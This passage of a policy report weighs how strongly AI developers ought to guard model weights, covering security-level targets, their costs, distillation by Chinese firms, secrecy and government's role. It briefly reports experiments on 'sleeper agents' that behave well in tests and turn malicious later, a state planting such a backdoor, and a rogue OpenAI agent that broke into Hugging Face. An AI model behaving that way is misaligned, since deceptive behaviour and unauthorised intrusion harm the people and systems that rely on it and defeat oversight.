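What would success look like? One supporter's standard is that even a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years, with a probability of 80% to 90%. A critic who used to work in formal security thinks nobody can protect a file in use that well, for three reasons:

- RAND's lists leave out many ordinary spying techniques.
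- A security system enforces a policy, and even perfect enforcement does not help if the policy's authors overlooked something.
- Companies would refuse the isolation and supply chain rules, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent.

The first is hard for outsiders to judge, since the people who know which techniques are missing can't publish them. The third has some support. The SL5 Task Force replaced government clearances with private vetting. To its credit, it did not call the two equivalent, and it doubts that private vetting is enough against the attacker it chose.

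Two years may also be longer than a developer needs to protect a model, because a model loses much of its value when better ones come out. If the risk is constant over time, an 80% chance of keeping the weights secure for two years means a 95% chance of keeping them secure for six months. If the critic is right and the two-year figure is only 50%, the six-month figure is still a worthwhile 84%. This calculation is too favorable to the defender in one respect, because an intruder who stays hidden for six months will be in position to steal the next model too.

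The critic would rather reduce the harm a theft could do than try to make theft impossible. That might mean fixing software flaws before anyone can steal a model and use it to find them. But the critic is pessimistic about this as well, because a company would first have to accept that its own defences will probably fail.

### The case for SL3 or SL4 first

Most of the case for a lower target is about the burden that better protection would place on companies. Rosen says they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could slow the development of new models.

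A developer that works 10% slower than its rivals loses 1.2 months of progress a year, and one that works 30% slower loses 3.6 months. Whether SL5 is worth such a slowdown depends on how much theft it prevents. Suppose the developer is six months ahead of a foreign state, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and SL5 would cut the annual chance of a theft from 50% to 10%. SL5 would then save an average of 2.4 months of lead a year. That is as much progress as a 20% slowdown would lose, so SL5 would be worth a 10% slowdown but not a 30% one. These figures are invented, and nobody has published a measurement of how much SL5 slows research. They also leave out the harm a thief could do with the model, which is a separate reason to want the protection.

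The calculation looks worse to the company than to its country, because a domestic rival that skips the security work gains 1.2 months a year on it whether or not any state attempts a theft. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom and treats it as a reason for government to act. The race can also defeat the purpose of the security, because if the rival takes the lead, a state will steal the rival's model instead.

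SL3 and SL4 would also stop a large share of the likely attackers. SL3 covers the criminals whose reach AI is now extending, and SL4 covers most routine state operations, which are far more common than top-priority ones. A state that fails with a $10 million operation can try again with a bigger one, but only by taking people and money from its other top priorities.

Supporters of SL5 can accept nearly all of this. Most work on SL3 also counts towards SL5, and a company that has not finished SL3 has no reason to hire bodyguards first. But they object to waiting, because chips and buildings take years to prepare. A developer that orders them only after reaching SL4 will have SL5 years later than one that orders them now. Comer and Young's finding that adding controls to general-purpose computers has limited upside also supports starting early, because it suggests that some of SL5 will need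 a new design.

### Catching up without the weights

Others doubt that weight theft deserves so much attention, because a rival can get much of a model's ability in other ways. The main way is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers.

Chinese developers have done this on a large scale. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities*, DeepSeek exchanged more than 150,000 messages with Claude, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and MiniMax more than 13 million. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges each, few enough for each account to look like a busy customer. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* refers to a later case in which 151 million training queries went to Alibaba, about nine times the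 total for the other three.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Sources disagree on how much distillation has helped them. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

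Limits on outgoing data do nothing to stop distillation. If an average answer is 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers take up about 64 gigabytes, or 3% of the size of a two-terabyte model, and the developer sends them to the copier as it would to any paying customer. The developer has to identify the copier from its accounts and its pattern of questions.

The second reason for doubt is that rivals are close behind anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, estimated in June that the United States led China by six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought China might have better models than it had shown. Mozilla now estimates that downloadable models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. At any given time, closed models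 can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long.

In some skills, there may be no gap left between Chinese and American models. Security researchers found that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu matched the latest American models at finding software flaws, though it trailed them in other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. A state that wanted a model only to find software flaws would have little reason to steal an American one. The comparison covers models available outside the companies, so it does not show that Zhipu had caught up with Anthropic's or OpenAI's unreleased models.

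The third alternative is know-how, which employees can take with them when they leave and which can sometimes leak through the equipment. A War on the Rocks article (2025) arguing for military-grade security describes an attack that reconstructs the architecture of a small AI model purely from its hardware's power use. A frontier model running on thousands of chips would be much harder to reconstruct this way.

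These are good reasons to spend less on guarding a model that is already on sale. They are much weaker for a model that the developer keeps to itself, because outsiders can't query it, and a spy with enough inside access to distil it may also be close to the weights. Distillation also gives the copier only part of the original's ability. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its strongest class of models, and that was a distillation case. Copiers will evidently try to reach the best model they can, and blocking them makes stealing the weights more attractive.

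Weight security is also meant to stop a state from altering a model, and distillation has no bearing on that purpose. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that behave well in tests and turn malicious later. A state that could write to a developer's files might plant such behaviour in a system that the army or a power company later relies on. The attacker would need to change the model only slightly and would not have to transfer two terabytes out of the developer's network.

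### Secrecy and the concentration of power

If a developer reached SL5, a small group of vetted people would work in restricted facilities with the most capable AI in the world, and almost nobody else would know what it could do. Staff might find it harder to raise concerns, because the rules that stop spies from taking documents out also stop whistleblowers.

Some in the industry already object to much milder restrictions. After a Chinese model helped stop the OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face, the site's co-founder Clement Delangue wrote that "secrecy is not the answer" and that all defenders needed stronger models without restrictions (quoted in teiss, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*). ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* reports a related warning from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the economic value of AI should reach beyond the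 few companies that build the models. The article also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for limits on open models. Hugging Face hosts open models and Microsoft sells AI services, so both have a commercial interest in wide access.

Delangue's complaint is about who may use a model, not who may copy it. A developer at SL3 can guard its weights while selling access to millions. At SL5, protecting the weights also limits access, because neither of the 2026 designs can serve a mass market.

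Strict security can also restrain the people in charge. If copying a model or changing its training takes several approvals, a chief executive cannot secretly do either. Anthropic's recommended controls on insiders cover chief executives too. But the controls work only if some of the approvers are independent of the executive, and they are not independent if the company chooses all of them itself.

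Outside evaluators could supply some of the independence. A developer might vet a few and let them work inside the sealed network. Each would be one more insider, but the added risk is small. At the illustrative rate of 0.1% a year per insider used earlier, ten evaluators would add about one percentage point to the annual chance that somebody helps a thief. The evaluators would need permission to publish at least their conclusions, or the public would be no better informed.

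### Who pays and who decides

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks developers' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks. Mehta quotes her as saying developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen calls for more government involvement and thinks companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist help.

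The economic argument for a requirement is that the company bears only part of the loss. Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. The same argument supports having the public pay for some of the protection, particularly protection beyond what a careful company would buy for itself.

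Regulators should require only what companies can achieve. They could require SL3 now, since both companies are reportedly close to it. Requiring SL5 now would amount to banning the models it covered, because nobody can buy all the necessary equipment. Some people would welcome such a ban, but they should argue for it openly.

Only government can provide some of what developers lack. Nevo wants faster security clearances so that companies can see intelligence about threats, and notes that the rules for nuclear power plants are a precedent for screening staff more strictly. The quarterly attacks in the sprint would use zero-days, physical break-ins and employees' logins, which would test a developer much harder than a commercial firm could. These attacks would be better at finding weaknesses than at certifying a security level. If each exercise counted as a single attempt, the 59 failed attempts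 in the earlier example would take almost 15 years.

Government help has limits. On the same day as the story about Anthropic and OpenAI, *The New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify that story either. If the report is right, some of the agencies that would advise developers have trouble keeping the same attacker out of their own systems. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes government involvement as probably necessary but warns that it carries its own risks.

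One of those risks is that whoever owns the only building where a model may run can decide when it runs and for whom. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo leaves open whether developers would have to use the new protections, receive incentives to do so or choose for themselves. Companies could delay for commercial reasons if the choice were theirs, but a government that made it for them could demand the model for its own purposes. RAND's scale offers no guidance on this question of control, because it mostly leaves out a developer's own government as an attacker.
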